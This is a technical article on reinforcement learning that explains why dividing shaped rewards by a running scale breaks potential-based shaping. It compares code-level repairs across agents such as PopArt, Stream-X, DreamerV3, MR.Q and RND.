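In the battery loop, the robot charges from 0 to 10 and drains back to 0 while the scale rises from 1 to 1.25. With no discounting and no task reward, an accurate critic trained on the shaped rewards estimates a value of 0 for an empty battery and −10 for a full one. The temporal-difference error is 10 − 10 − 0 = 0 for charging and −10 + 0 + 10 = 0 for draining, so both errors remain zero when divided by the scale. Dividing the rewards instead of the errors left a gain of 2.

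The identity also holds for multi-step errors, as long as the program divides the whole error by one number. It holds with a target network too, because that older copy of the network gives estimates in the same units as the current one.

The divisor must be independent of the reward in the error it divides. Suppose the last step of an episode gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the scale is 1 after a 0 and 1.1 after a 10. The critic's estimate then settles at 4.76 instead of 5, because the positive errors are divided by 1.1 and the negative ones by 1. Return-based scaling has this flaw in principle, since each reward enters the statistics before the update. With all-time statistics, the effect soon becomes negligible. After 10,000 steps, a reward three standard deviations from the mean changes the standard deviation of the rewards by only about 0.04 per cent.

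### Shaping as a choice of initial values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011), first published in 2003, extends the same identity to the whole course of learning. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ and moves each one towards $r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. The paper compares a learner that receives shaping terms and starts from a table $Q_0$ with one that receives no shaping and starts from $Q_0 + \Phi$. Wiewiora proved that, given the same experiences, the two tables change by the same amounts at every step.

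The proof is by induction. At the start, the second table exceeds the first by $\Phi(s)$ in every entry. Suppose this is still true after some number of updates. The second learner's next error is then

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big) - Q(s,a) - \Phi(s) = r + F + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $F$ is the shaping term. The right-hand side is the first learner's error, so both tables change equally and still differ by $\Phi$. If the learners choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state, as almost all do, they also behave identically. The result extends to eligibility traces, fading records of recent states or gradients that let one error update several earlier estimates.

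If both learners divide their errors by the same sequence of scales, the induction works unchanged, because at each step they multiply equal errors by the same number, $\alpha/\sigma_t$ instead of $\alpha$.

Dividing the rewards step by step breaks the proof. Let $c_t = 1/\sigma_t$, and start the second table from $Q_0 + c\Phi$ for some constant $c$. As long as the tables differ by $c\Phi$, the second learner's error minus the first's is

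$$(c - c_t)\,F_t$$

The errors agree only while the scale stays at its initial value or the shaping term is zero. In the battery loop, $c$ is 1 and $c_t$ falls to 0.8 on the draining step, where $F_t$ is −10. The shaped learner's error is therefore higher by 2, which equals the gain from the loop, and from then on no choice of initial values reproduces its learning.

A neural network usually can't be initialized to an arbitrary function $\Phi$, but the argument still applies if the unshaped critic outputs the network's estimate plus a fixed $\Phi(s)$. This $\Phi$ has no trainable weights, so both critics have the same gradients as well as the same errors.

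The equivalence also means that a bad potential has the same effect as bad initial values. Wiewiora cites results showing that in tasks with a goal, an agent whose initial values are below the optimal ones may need exponentially many steps to reach the goal for the first time. With optimistic initial values in a deterministic environment, the number of steps is polynomial. In the Atari game Skiing, where every step brings a large negative reward, Schaul and colleagues started the critic's output near the average return instead of near zero. The agent passed human level in under 2 billion frames, whereas a critic that started near zero could take 500 million frames to get its average estimate right. With tabular values, adding a constant to every initial value is the same as shaping with that constant as the potential of every non-terminal state.

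### What shaping still changes

The two learners match exactly only if they share the same scale $\sigma$. If each computes $\sigma$ from its own rewards, shaping affects the 
result. In the robot's single episode, shaping lowers $\sigma$ from 5.49 to 3.24, so the same raw error moves the critic 1.7 times as far.

A needlessly large potential has the opposite effect. Adding 100 to the potential of every state except the final one raises $\sigma$ to about 54 for this episode. With plain gradient descent, the critic would then learn about a tenth as fast as it would without shaping. If its estimates start near zero, it would also have to lower them all by about 100.

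Computing the scale from the TD errors would remove this influence, because the two learners have equal errors. Schaul and colleagues considered and rejected this option. As a critic becomes accurate, its errors shrink, so dividing by their recent size magnifies the remaining noise. They illustrated the problem with a linear model that had to output zero for every random input. Error-based scaling sped up learning at first, then made the error jump a thousandfold, and this cycle kept repeating.

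Unequal step sizes are harmless in a table, where each estimate has its own entry and eventually reaches the right value. A neural network shares weights between states, so it may not be able to fit every value. Suppose two equally common states have values of 0 and 10, but the network can only give them the same estimate. With equal step sizes, the estimate settles at 5. If errors are always divided by 1 in the first state and by 1.25 in the second, it settles at 4.44. Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) analysed this kind of reweighting in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*. They consider it mostly benign for a critic but potentially harmful for a policy if the step size depends on the chosen action. An action with a smaller advantage but a larger step size can then gain more probability than a better action. A single running scale that changes slowly avoids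 most of this problem because it gives nearly the same step size to every action in a state.

### The Atari experiments of 2021

Schaul and colleagues tested their method with an agent based on the 2019 agent R2D2, in which 192 programs played in parallel and a single learner trained on the stored experience. They used 57 Atari games, with a billion frames per game and one random seed. The original R2D2 trained on about 30 times as many frames.

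Return-based scaling made no meaningful difference to the scores when the agent had only one value output, or head. The researchers attributed this mainly to Adam, the agent's optimiser, which already divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. They could not check this by removing Adam, because an agent trained with plain gradient descent played no better than chance.

A second version had ten heads, one for each combination of five discounts between 0 and 1 with clipped or unclipped rewards. At the start of each episode, a selection rule picked the head that seemed most likely to score well. Without scaling, the heads' losses typically differed a hundredfold between discounts and by even more between clipped and unclipped rewards, and the ten-head agent scored about the same as the one-head agent. With a separate $\sigma$ for each head, the ten-head agent's scores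 rose substantially on every overall measure, and all ten heads predicted returns more accurately.

Part of that gain came from clipped rewards. Clipping counts rewards but ignores their size, which suits many Atari games, and in the one-head comparison it gave a clearly higher mean score than any other scaling method. The ten-head agent could choose a clipped head whenever that earned more points. The comparison between the two ten-head agents is therefore the fairest test of scaling, though a single seed is weak evidence about any individual game.

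PopArt, with untuned settings, did almost as well on ten heads but had a much lower median score. The two methods differed most visibly in Asterix, where the score reset produces a reward of −1,000,000. If the first reset comes after 100 million steps, it raises an all-time $\sigma$ to at least 100, and the scale then falls very slowly. PopArt gave each new update a weight of 0.001, so the effect of a reset on its scale nearly disappears within about 20,000 updates, and the next reset causes another jump. This fits the repeated collapses in PopArt's scores, although even with a perfect scale the agent would still have to learn to stop just before the counter resets.

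### Agents that learn from every step

A streaming agent updates its networks after every step and then discards the experience. The scale can change at every update, and there is no batch to average out a bad update. Two overlapping groups at the University of Alberta showed in 2024 that deep networks could learn this way, but they applied the divisor at different points in the calculation.

Vasan, Elsayed and colleagues (2024) divided the TD error by Schaul and colleagues' $\sigma$ in *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers*. Their algorithm, Action Value Gradient (AVG), can't compute the return from every step without storing the episode, so it uses only the total reward from the start of each episode. For the robot's episode, this shortcut gives a scale of 5.8 instead of 5.5 without shaping and 3.2 with shaping. $\sigma$ stays at 1 until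 more than one episode is complete. The jump that follows changes the critic's step size but leaves no residual shaping reward. AVG's policy learns from how the critic's estimate changes with the action, and $\Phi(s)$ doesn't depend on the action, so the potential doesn't affect the policy update either.

On Humanoid, a simulated walking task, the value targets ranged from −20 to 8,000. To keep learning stable, AVG scales its temporal-difference errors and also normalises its observations and the features in the network's second-to-last layer. Vasan and colleagues tested all eight combinations of these three techniques, with 300 hyperparameter settings each, and using all three performed best overall. With the same additions, an older streaming actor-critic roughly matched AVG, but a one-step version of soft actor-critic still failed on some tasks, and a one-step version of TD3 failed on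 all of them.

*Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) divides the reward instead. Its Stream-X algorithms keep the same kind of accumulator as the PPO wrappers, update its standard deviation at every step, and divide the reward by it before forming the TD error. Shaping terms therefore leave a residual whenever the scale changes. Suppose that in the first two steps of training the robot charges from 0 to 10 and drains back to 0, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The code sets the first scale to 1, and the second is about 7.1. The discounted shaping terms then add up to about 8.5 instead of zero, which is as much as six parcels are worth at the second step's scale.

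The residual shrinks as data accumulate, because Stream-X weights all steps equally. Elsayed and colleagues also tried an exponential average with a decay of 0.99999, which performed about as well. With that average, doubling the spread of new accumulator values makes the scale drift by about 1.5 per cent over a 1,000-step episode, no matter how late in training the change happens.

A heavily revised 2026 version of the paper reports results on 58 Atari games and 50 control tasks, with one fixed setting per algorithm. It also reports tests that remove one ingredient at a time, with 30 runs per variant. Removing reward scaling severely lowered the score in the Atari game Frostbite but hardly changed it in Enduro. The earlier version limited each update with a single step size for the whole network. The new one divides each weight's update by a slowly decaying record of that weight's largest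 recent update, so no weight can move by more than the nominal step size. Both limits act after the code computes the TD error, so neither adds to the residual.

Neither group used potential-based shaping or compared dividing rewards with dividing errors in the same agent. Some later work addressed other weaknesses of streaming agents. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) adds a second loss that helps the network learn useful features, and describes QRC(λ), a 2025 algorithm by Elelimy and colleagues that changes the objective the critic minimises. In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot in simulation with PPO, then used streaming updates to adapt it to a stuck leg, a slippery floor or shifted goals. Success rates rose by up to 90 per cent over the unadapted policy,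 and the choice of optimiser strongly affected stability. A shaped critic could switch safely from PPO to streaming in the same way if the streaming code divided errors, because its estimates would stay in raw units, whereas a new reward scaler would change the units the critic has to predict in.

The work of Sharifnassab and colleagues bears most directly on where to put the divisor. They choose the step size so that the critic's estimate for the present state moves by a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the TD error. To first order, this requires

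$$\alpha_t = \frac{\eta}{\lVert\nabla\hat V(s_t)\rVert^2}$$

If the rewards and the critic's estimates double, the intended change doubles too, so the rule needs no particular reward scale. Their actor-critic, Intentional AC, also divides the error in the policy's update by a running average of its absolute size. They removed reward scaling from this agent and from Stream-AC, the Stream-X actor-critic in its earlier form. The table gives average returns on four simulated robots.

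| Robot | Stream-AC | Stream-AC, unscaled rewards | Intentional AC | Intentional AC, unscaled rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4898 | 558 | 5513 | 5423 |
| HalfCheetah | 4830 | 573 | 5064 | 3986 |
| Hopper | 2113 | 295 | 2254 | 2094 |
| Humanoid | 4920 | 1011 | 6227 | 5534 |

Without reward scaling, Stream-AC lost about 80 to 90 per cent of its return, probably because its earlier update rule in effect clips TD errors at ±1, so an error of 5 and an error of 500 move the critic equally far. Intentional AC lost 21 per cent on HalfCheetah and between 2 and 11 per cent on the other environments. An agent like Intentional AC can therefore use raw shaped rewards with a modest loss of return, leaving no reward scale to drift.

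Intentional AC also clips TD errors, at 20 times their long-run typical size. Unlike reward clipping, this can't stop the potentials from cancelling. By Wiewiora's argument, the shaped learner has the same errors as the unshaped learner with shifted initial values, so both learners clip their errors identically and keep the same running averages. They are exactly equivalent even without a shared scale, because the rewards enter these statistics only through the errors.

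## Scaling a shaped reward so that the potentials still cancel

Normalising value targets or dividing temporal-difference errors avoids applying the running scale to the potentials, but both methods change how the critic learns. A program that already scales its rewards can often keep doing so with a smaller change. A quick test is the earlier choice between a direct route that earns 1.0 and a detour that earns 0.9 but passes through a potential of 10. When the scale rises from 1 to 1.02 between the steps, ordinary division scores the detour at 1.08 and the direct route at 0.98, and a repair should make the direct route score higher again.

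### Adding the shaping term after the scaler

The least work is to change the order of two lines, so that the code scales the task reward and then adds the shaping term at full size:

$$\frac{r_t}{\sigma_t} + F_t$$

```
sigma = scaler.update(r)
phi_next = 0 if done else phi(next_state)
reward = r / sigma + gamma * phi_next - phi(state)
```

The shaping terms are not divided by the scale, so they add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ however much the scale changes. On the detour, the agent receives 10 and then 0.9/1.02 − 10, a total of 0.88. The direct route gives a higher total, 0.98.

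Scaling the task reward before adding the shaping term also helps the critic. Suppose the critic has settled at scale $\sigma_V$, with estimate $V(s)/\sigma_V - \Phi(s)$. If the scale then changes to $\sigma_t$, the shaping still cancels in the TD error, and the only mismatch is $r_t(1/\sigma_t - 1/\sigma_V)$, from the task reward. If the code instead divides the sum $r_t + F_t$ by the scale, the mismatch also includes $F_t(1/\sigma_t - 1/\sigma_V)$.

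The drawback is that the balance between hint and task shifts during training. Multiplying the new reward by $\sigma_t$ gives $r_t + \sigma_t F_t$, so the potential in the task's own units is $\sigma_t\Phi$. Suppose the scale rises from 0.5 to 5 over a training run, so that the scaled reward for a parcel falls from 20 to 2, while a full battery adds 10 to the potential throughout. A full battery is then worth half a parcel at the start and five parcels at the end.

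This doesn't change the optimal policy, but it can slow learning. Müller and Kudenko's bounds keep the potential below the goal reward if the critic's initial values are 0. After scaling, the upper limit for the warehouse robot falls from 20 to 2, so a potential of 10 exceeds it. The bounds describe an untrained critic, so this matters most if the scale rises early. A designer can allow for it by choosing the potential in scaled units from the start. If the scaler brings the spread of returns to about 1, a potential of the same order is a sensible first guess.

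Adding the shaping terms after scaling causes two problems. The scaler no longer receives those terms, so they can't steady the scale, and the reward for the first parcel after 999 empty steps is again scaled to about 31.6. This order also fails with the replay-buffer algorithms in Stable-Baselines3, which fetch the unscaled reward directly from VecNormalize. If the shaping wrapper sits outside VecNormalize, the shaping terms never reach the buffer.

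### Freezing the scale during each episode

Another small change is to let the statistics update in the background while the divisor stays fixed from reset to reset. With $\sigma_e$ as the scale at the start of episode $e$, the reward is

$$\frac{r_t + F_t}{\sigma_e}$$

```
on reset:
    sigma_used = scaler.current()
on each step:
    scaler.update(r + F)
    reward = (r + F) / sigma_used
```

If the scale is frozen at $\sigma_e$ for an episode, the shaping terms add up to $-\Phi(s_0)/\sigma_e$, which the agent's actions during that episode can't change. The two routes score 1.0 and 0.9 if the frozen scale is 1, and 0.98 and 0.88 if it is 1.02. Freezing the scale also gives the task reward the same weight at every step of an episode, while adding the shaping term after the scaler does not.

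If the scale switches between steps $k-1$ and $k$ after all, the residual has a single term:

$$\gamma^k\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{old}}} - \frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\right)\Phi(s_k)$$

A switch from 1 to 1.02 in the detour's middle state leaves 0.196, and the wrong route wins again.

A program can easily change the scale mid-episode by accident. Parallel copies of an environment finish their episodes at different times, so the program might refresh one shared scale after every rollout instead of between episodes. In the quadruped example, a full episode of 1,000 steps spans about 42 rollouts of 24 steps. If the scale rises by 6 per cent over the episode, a robot that holds a potential of 10 throughout collects about 0.57 in residual reward, almost exactly what it would collect if the scale moved at every step. Freezing the scale during each rollout removes the jitter within the rollout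 but hardly reduces the residual from slow drift.

Each copy therefore needs its own frozen scale. The critic then receives rewards on several scales at once, up to 6 per cent apart in this example, and has no information about which one applies unless the program includes the scale in the critic's input.

Freezing the scale also removes the protection against unexpectedly large rewards. If the scale is 1 and a reward of −1,000,000 arrives, as in Asterix, the learner receives it at full size, and the scale can't adjust until the next reset. The first episode also needs a scale before there are any data. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) handle a similar problem with observations by running a random agent for a few steps before training begins. The same run could supply the first reward scale.

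A task that never ends has no resets at which to change the scale. We can instead change the scale when the potential is zero, because the formula then gives a residual of zero whatever the new scale is. For the warehouse robot, this happens when its battery is empty.

### Dividing a whole batch by one number

A program can also store raw rewards and delay the division until it has a batch to learn from. All the terms then have one divisor, as in Stable-Baselines3's replay buffers. But the critic's estimates also enter the calculation, so they must be in the same units as the rewards. The simplest way to ensure that is to leave the critic in raw units and divide only what the policy learns from:

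```
store r + F without scaling
advantage = estimate from raw rewards and raw critic values
S = smoothed scale of the returns
policy learns from advantage / S
```

The potentials cancel in the raw totals, before the division by $S$. In the two-route example these totals are 1.0 and 0.9, and dividing both by the same positive $S$ can't reverse their order. Dividing after summing also weights the task reward evenly. This method requires access to the learner's code, since a wrapper around the environment can't do it.

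Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, use this arrangement in DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains on imagined experience. They build each return $R_t^\lambda$ from unscaled rewards and critic values, and train the policy on

$$\frac{R_t^\lambda - v(s_t)}{\max(1, S)}$$

Here $v$ is the critic's estimate. $S$ is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns in a batch, smoothed by an exponential average that keeps 99 per cent of its old value at each update. The percentiles prevent a few extreme episodes from setting the scale. The floor of 1 avoids magnifying sparse rewards.

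The critic in DreamerV3 needs no running scale. It assigns probabilities to a row of bins whose spacing grows exponentially, and the training loss depends on those probabilities, not on the size of the bin values. The critic's estimate is the probability-weighted average of the bin values, so it is in raw units. The potentials still cancel because the program adds rewards and estimates in those units. Applying a nonlinear function to the rewards themselves, as in the multi-task PopArt experiments, would stop the potentials from cancelling.

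Shaping still has two side effects in such an agent. A network predicts the rewards in imagined experience, so if it must also predict the shaping terms, they cancel only to the extent that its predictions are accurate. Shaping also changes $S$. Suppose the unshaped returns span 20 and the potential is close to the true value of each state. The shaped returns then barely differ between states, so $S$ may drop to its floor, and the same advantage would weigh up to 20 times as much relative to the bonus for varied actions. The agent would explore less, even though the potentials cancel exactly.

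If the critic does learn scaled values, the program must remember which scale they belong to. MR.Q, which Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, shows how. Its critic learns from replayed stretches of $H$ steps, and with shaping added its target would be

$$\frac{1}{\bar r}\left(\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t(r_t + F_t) + \gamma^H\,\bar r'\,Q'(s_H)\right)$$

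The divisor $\bar r$ is the average absolute reward in the replay buffer. $Q'$ is the value estimate from the target network, the older copy of the critic, and $\bar r'$ is the average that was in force when that copy was in training. Multiplying by $\bar r'$ converts the old estimate back to raw units. If the converted estimate is $V(s_H) - \Phi(s_H)$, the bracket becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^H V(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$$

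All the potentials between $s_0$ and $s_H$ have gone, and so has that of $s_H$.

MR.Q changes $\bar r$ only when it refreshes the target network, and it has no equivalent of PopArt's correction to the last layer. After a change, the critic has to learn the new units before the next refresh. If $\bar r$ falls by 2 per cent and the critic has made only half the adjustment by then, the converted estimates are about 1 per cent too small in size. In the two-route example with one-step targets, the middle state's estimate is then −9.01 instead of −9.1, and the detour's target is 0.991 against 0.990 for the direct route, which is just enough to switch the choice to the detour. With targets of two steps or more, the sum covers the whole detour and the error disappears.

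More commonly, shaping would shrink the critic's targets by raising the average absolute reward. If the robot delivers a parcel every 100 steps, that average is 0.1 without shaping. If the robot's charge also changes by 1 on every step, shaping raises the average to about 1.1, so the targets shrink roughly elevenfold.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested MR.Q without this scaling, using five seeds on each of four benchmarks. The average normalised score changed by −0.04 on Gym's walking tasks, by −0.01 or less on two sets of control tasks, and by +0.18 on Atari (interval −0.25 to 0.56). None of these changes is clearly different from zero, so a designer who wants to add shaping to MR.Q could probably switch the scaling off and lose little performance.

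Lee and colleagues chose to scale the reward itself in their agent SimbaV2, so that the actor and the critic would both benefit. They divide each reward by

$$\max\left(\sqrt{\sigma_{t,G}^2 + \epsilon},\ \frac{G_{t,\max}}{G_{\max}}\right)$$

where $\sigma_{t,G}$ is the running standard deviation of an accumulator like the one in the PPO wrappers, $G_{t,\max}$ is the accumulator's highest value so far, and $G_{\max}$ is the largest return the critic can represent. (The paper prints the accumulator's decay factor as $1-\gamma$ rather than $\gamma$, which is probably a misprint.) Like the PPO wrappers, SimbaV2 doesn't subtract a mean.

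When the second term in the maximum is larger, the scale can only increase, and does so only when the accumulator reaches a new high. Whether this harms shaping depends on when the program divides the rewards by the scale. If it divides each reward before storing it, a replayed batch mixes scales and the potentials don't fully cancel. If it divides when it draws the batch, all the rewards in the batch have the same scale, though the critic still has to adjust when that scale changes. The formula is consistent with both, so anyone who adds shaping to SimbaV2 will need to check the code to see when it divides.

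### Scaling the potential and storing the result

The last repair keeps the step-by-step division but applies it to the potential instead of to the difference between potentials. Let $\Psi_t$ be the scaled potential of $s_t$. The reward is

$$\frac{r_t}{\sigma_t} + \gamma\Psi_{t+1} - \Psi_t$$

The natural definition is $\Psi_t = \Phi(s_t)/\sigma_t$, but if the scaler updates before it divides, $\sigma_t$ already includes the reward at step $t$, which the agent has not yet received when it arrives in $s_t$. The newest scale available on arrival is $\sigma_{t-1}$. Using it works equally well, because the cancellation requires only that the code later subtracts the same number that it added. So the code computes $\Psi$ once, on arrival, and keeps it:

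```
on reset:
    psi = phi(state) / scaler.current()
on each step:
    sigma = scaler.update(r)
    psi_next = 0 if done else phi(next_state) / sigma
    reward = r / sigma + gamma * psi_next - psi
    psi = psi_next
```

On arrival, the code adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})/\sigma_t$, as the ordinary wrapper does. On departure, it subtracts the stored number instead of dividing the potential again by a newer scale, so the robot gives back the amount it received even if the scale has changed. On the detour, the robot receives 10, which the code stores, and on the next step it receives 0.9/1.02 − 10. The total is 0.88, against 0.98 for the direct route.

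In this example the totals match those from adding the shaping term after the scaler, because the scale starts at 1. If the scale rose from 5 to 5.1 instead, shaping added after the scaler would be worth 10 parcels in the middle state, while the scaled potential would be worth 2. Scaling the potential is worth the extra work because it keeps the potential's value in parcels roughly the same throughout training.

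It does not remove the critic's lag. If the critic has settled at 1.02, its TD error contains about +0.196 of leaked shaping on the detour's first step and −0.196 on the second. These errors cancel over the route, whereas under ordinary division they add up to the residual.

### Potentials that change with time

The guarantee for a scaled potential comes from Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 theorem. Its proof follows the one for fixed potentials. Let $Q_t(s,a)$ be the best expected scaled return from step $t$ without shaping. Subtracting the present potential from both sides of the Bellman equation gives

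$$Q_t(s,a) - \Psi_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r_t}{\sigma_t} + \gamma\Psi_{t+1} - \Psi_t + \gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q_{t+1}(s',a') - \Psi_{t+1}\big)\right]$$

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task. $\Psi_t$ is already fixed when the agent chooses an action in $s_t$, so subtracting it changes every action's value by the same amount.

Under Bahrpeyma's conditions, the program must know each potential when it uses it and must treat the end of the episode as it would with a fixed potential. In a task that never ends, dividing by a running scale could make the potentials unbounded if the scale approached zero, so the scaler needs a floor.

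Bahrpeyma's caution about potentials that depend on the learner's internal quantities applies here too, because the theorem covers only a process that includes the running statistics. This makes little difference to the cancellation, since the stored terms add up to $-\Psi_0$ along every trajectory, whatever moved the scale. It matters more for a critic that takes only the state as input, because the state doesn't determine which $\Psi_t$ the code has stored, so the critic learns an average.

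Shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to a choice of initial values, but this equivalence is lost when the potential changes. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) point out in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that Devlin and Kudenko also proved this. Wiewiora's equivalence depends on a constant gap of $\Phi(s)$ between two tables, and with a changing potential the gap would have to change even in states that the agent isn't visiting.

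A later extension of the theorem was wrong. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method for turning any hint, such as a bonus for moving right or down in a grid, into a potential. The method learns a second value function $\Phi_t(s,a)$ from the negated hint while the agent trains, and adds the shaping term $\gamma\Phi_{t+1}(s',a') - \Phi_t(s,a)$. They argued that starting this function at zero would leave the optimal policy unchanged. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that the optimal policy can still change.

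The shaping terms from step $t$ onwards add up to $-\Phi_t(s,a)$. Because the potential depends on the action, this sum can differ between two actions in the same state. There is no difference at the first step, when the potential is still zero, but the potential changes as training continues. The agent may then prefer a worse action unless the program adds the current $\Phi_t(s,a)$ back before comparing actions. The original tests didn't reveal this problem because they used only good hints, which speed up learning. When Behboudian and colleagues corrected the method, it no longer learned faster from good hints.

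The scaled potential $\Psi_t$ avoids this flaw because it doesn't depend on the action about to be taken. A potential that depends on actions would have the same flaw.

Behboudian and colleagues proposed a replacement, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which follows the hint early in training and then phases it out. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the hint's weight as starting at 1 and falling by a fixed amount after each episode until it reaches zero. A weight that changes only between episodes would also let true potentials cancel.

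Shaping is harder to get right with a replay buffer. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on Devlin and Kudenko's theorem to keep improving a learned potential throughout training, but Bahrpeyma questions whether the theorem covers stored experience whose shaping terms are recalculated later. With a scaled potential, the safe way to reproduce the original rewards is to store both $\Psi_t$ and $\Psi_{t+1}$ with each transition. However, a random batch then mixes potentials from many points in training, and the critic has to fit them all at once, so one divisor per batch is the better choice for agents with a replay buffer.

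Whether the code scales the potential or adds the shaping term after the scaler, it still divides the task reward by a different number at each step, so the weight of that reward still changes. The robot that put off a delivery because the scale was falling still puts it off.

### Why a separate running scale fails

A designer might instead give the task reward and the shaping term a running scale each, so that large task rewards can't disturb the shaping:

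$$\frac{r_t}{\sigma^R_t} + \frac{F_t}{\sigma^F_t}$$

The residual identity applies unchanged to the shaping term, with $c_t = 1/\sigma^F_t$. If the task scale stays at 1 while the shaping scale rises from 1 to 1.02, the direct route scores 1.0 and the detour scores higher, at 10 + 0.9 − 10/1.02, or about 1.10.

Giving the shaping terms their own scale can even increase the drift. Suppose 100 shaping terms have alternated between +1 and −1, and the robot then charges by 10 in one step and drains by 10 in the next, with no discounting. An all-time standard deviation rises to 1.40 when the robot charges and 1.71 when it drains. After scaling, the robot receives 7.12 and loses 5.83, so it keeps 18 per cent of what it received. If the scale had been shared and parcel rewards had held it at 3 beforehand, the same loop would have raised it to only 3.15 and then 3.28, and the robot would have kept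 about 4 per cent.

The shaping can have its own scale and still cancel if the designer applies that scale to the potential. When the agent arrives in state $s$, the code could divide $\Phi(s)$ by a running standard deviation of the potentials seen so far and store the result to reuse when the agent leaves $s$.

### Curiosity bonuses with their own scale

Separate scaling is common because it suits a different kind of added reward. In random network distillation (RND), one network learns to predict the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. The prediction error is large in unfamiliar situations, and the agent receives it as a bonus for exploring. Burda and colleagues divide this bonus by a running standard deviation of its returns, because its size varies greatly between environments and over training. They normalise it once per rollout of 128 steps. *DEIR* (2023) follows their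 example but also subtracts a running mean, and its averages keep 90 per cent of their old value at each rollout. If the spread of the bonuses doubles, the scale rises from one rollout to the next by 10 per cent if the code averages the standard deviation, or by 14 per cent if it averages the square of the standard deviation.

This does no harm to a curiosity bonus, because the bonuses were never meant to cancel. Reusing the code for potential-based shaping causes three problems. First, the moving scale leaves a residual at every rollout boundary. Second, subtracting a mean makes the total depend on the length of the episode. Third, the curiosity return continues after the game ends, which Burda and colleagues found led to more exploration. If the shaping term is in that stream, each new episode subtracts a starting potential $\gamma^T\Phi(s_0)$, which an agent can make smaller by prolonging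 the previous episode. The shaping term should therefore go in a stream that stops with the episode, and it must use that stream's discount $\gamma$, since RND can discount the two streams differently.

Forbes and colleagues have worked on making such bonuses cancel. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proposed the first version in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, under the name PBIM. It pays each bonus as it arises and takes the accumulated total back on the last step of the episode. Their more general method, GRM, can take each bonus back after a delay of $D$ steps:

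$$F'_t = F_t - \gamma^{-D}F_{t-D}$$

The factor $\gamma^{-D}$ makes up for the discounting in between. Forbes and colleagues found that both methods prevented agents from settling on suboptimal policies in two small test environments and could speed up training.

The formulas that define PBIM and GRM contain no moving divisor, so the programmer decides whether to scale the bonus before or after converting it with either method. Even the "normalized" version of PBIM subtracts an estimated average bonus rather than dividing by a scale. Suppose a bonus of 5 arrives when the scale is 1, the scale rises to 1.25 before the bonus is subtracted, and there is no discounting. If the code divides by the scale before converting, it adds 5 and later subtracts 5. If it converts first, it adds 5 but later subtracts only 4, so the agent gains 1.

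Even in the right order, the proof has a small gap. GRM requires that a bonus not depend on later actions, but a scale computed from a finished rollout does depend on them. With 128 copies of 128 steps each, one action has very little influence on the scale.

The problem is worse in long episodes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, taking back a bonus after 1,000 steps means subtracting about 23,000 times its size. A reward clip would remove nearly all of that subtraction, and without a clip the critic has to learn from an enormous penalty. This may help explain why Forbes and colleagues found that PBIM, GRM and PIES all failed to outperform plain RND in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Their newer method, ADOPS, did better. It uses the critic's separate estimates for task reward and bonus, and changes the bonus only where the bonus would alter which action looks best. This comparison requires estimates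 in current units, so if the bonus scale moves and the critic lags behind, ADOPS could adjust the bonus incorrectly.

### The repairs compared

The first four rows below restore the direct route in the two-route example. The last does not.

| Change to the code | Do the potentials cancel? | Is the task reward weighted evenly? | What must the program store? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the shaping term after the scaler | Yes | No | Nothing new |
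| Freeze the scale during each episode | Yes, unless it switches mid-episode | Yes, within each episode | One scale for each copy of the environment |
| Divide a whole batch by one number | Yes, if the critic's values are in matching units | Yes, on the same condition | Raw rewards, and the critic's scale if it learns scaled values |
| Scale the potential on arrival | Yes | No | One scaled potential for each copy, or two for each replayed transition |
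| Give the shaping term its own running scale | No | No | Two sets of running statistics |
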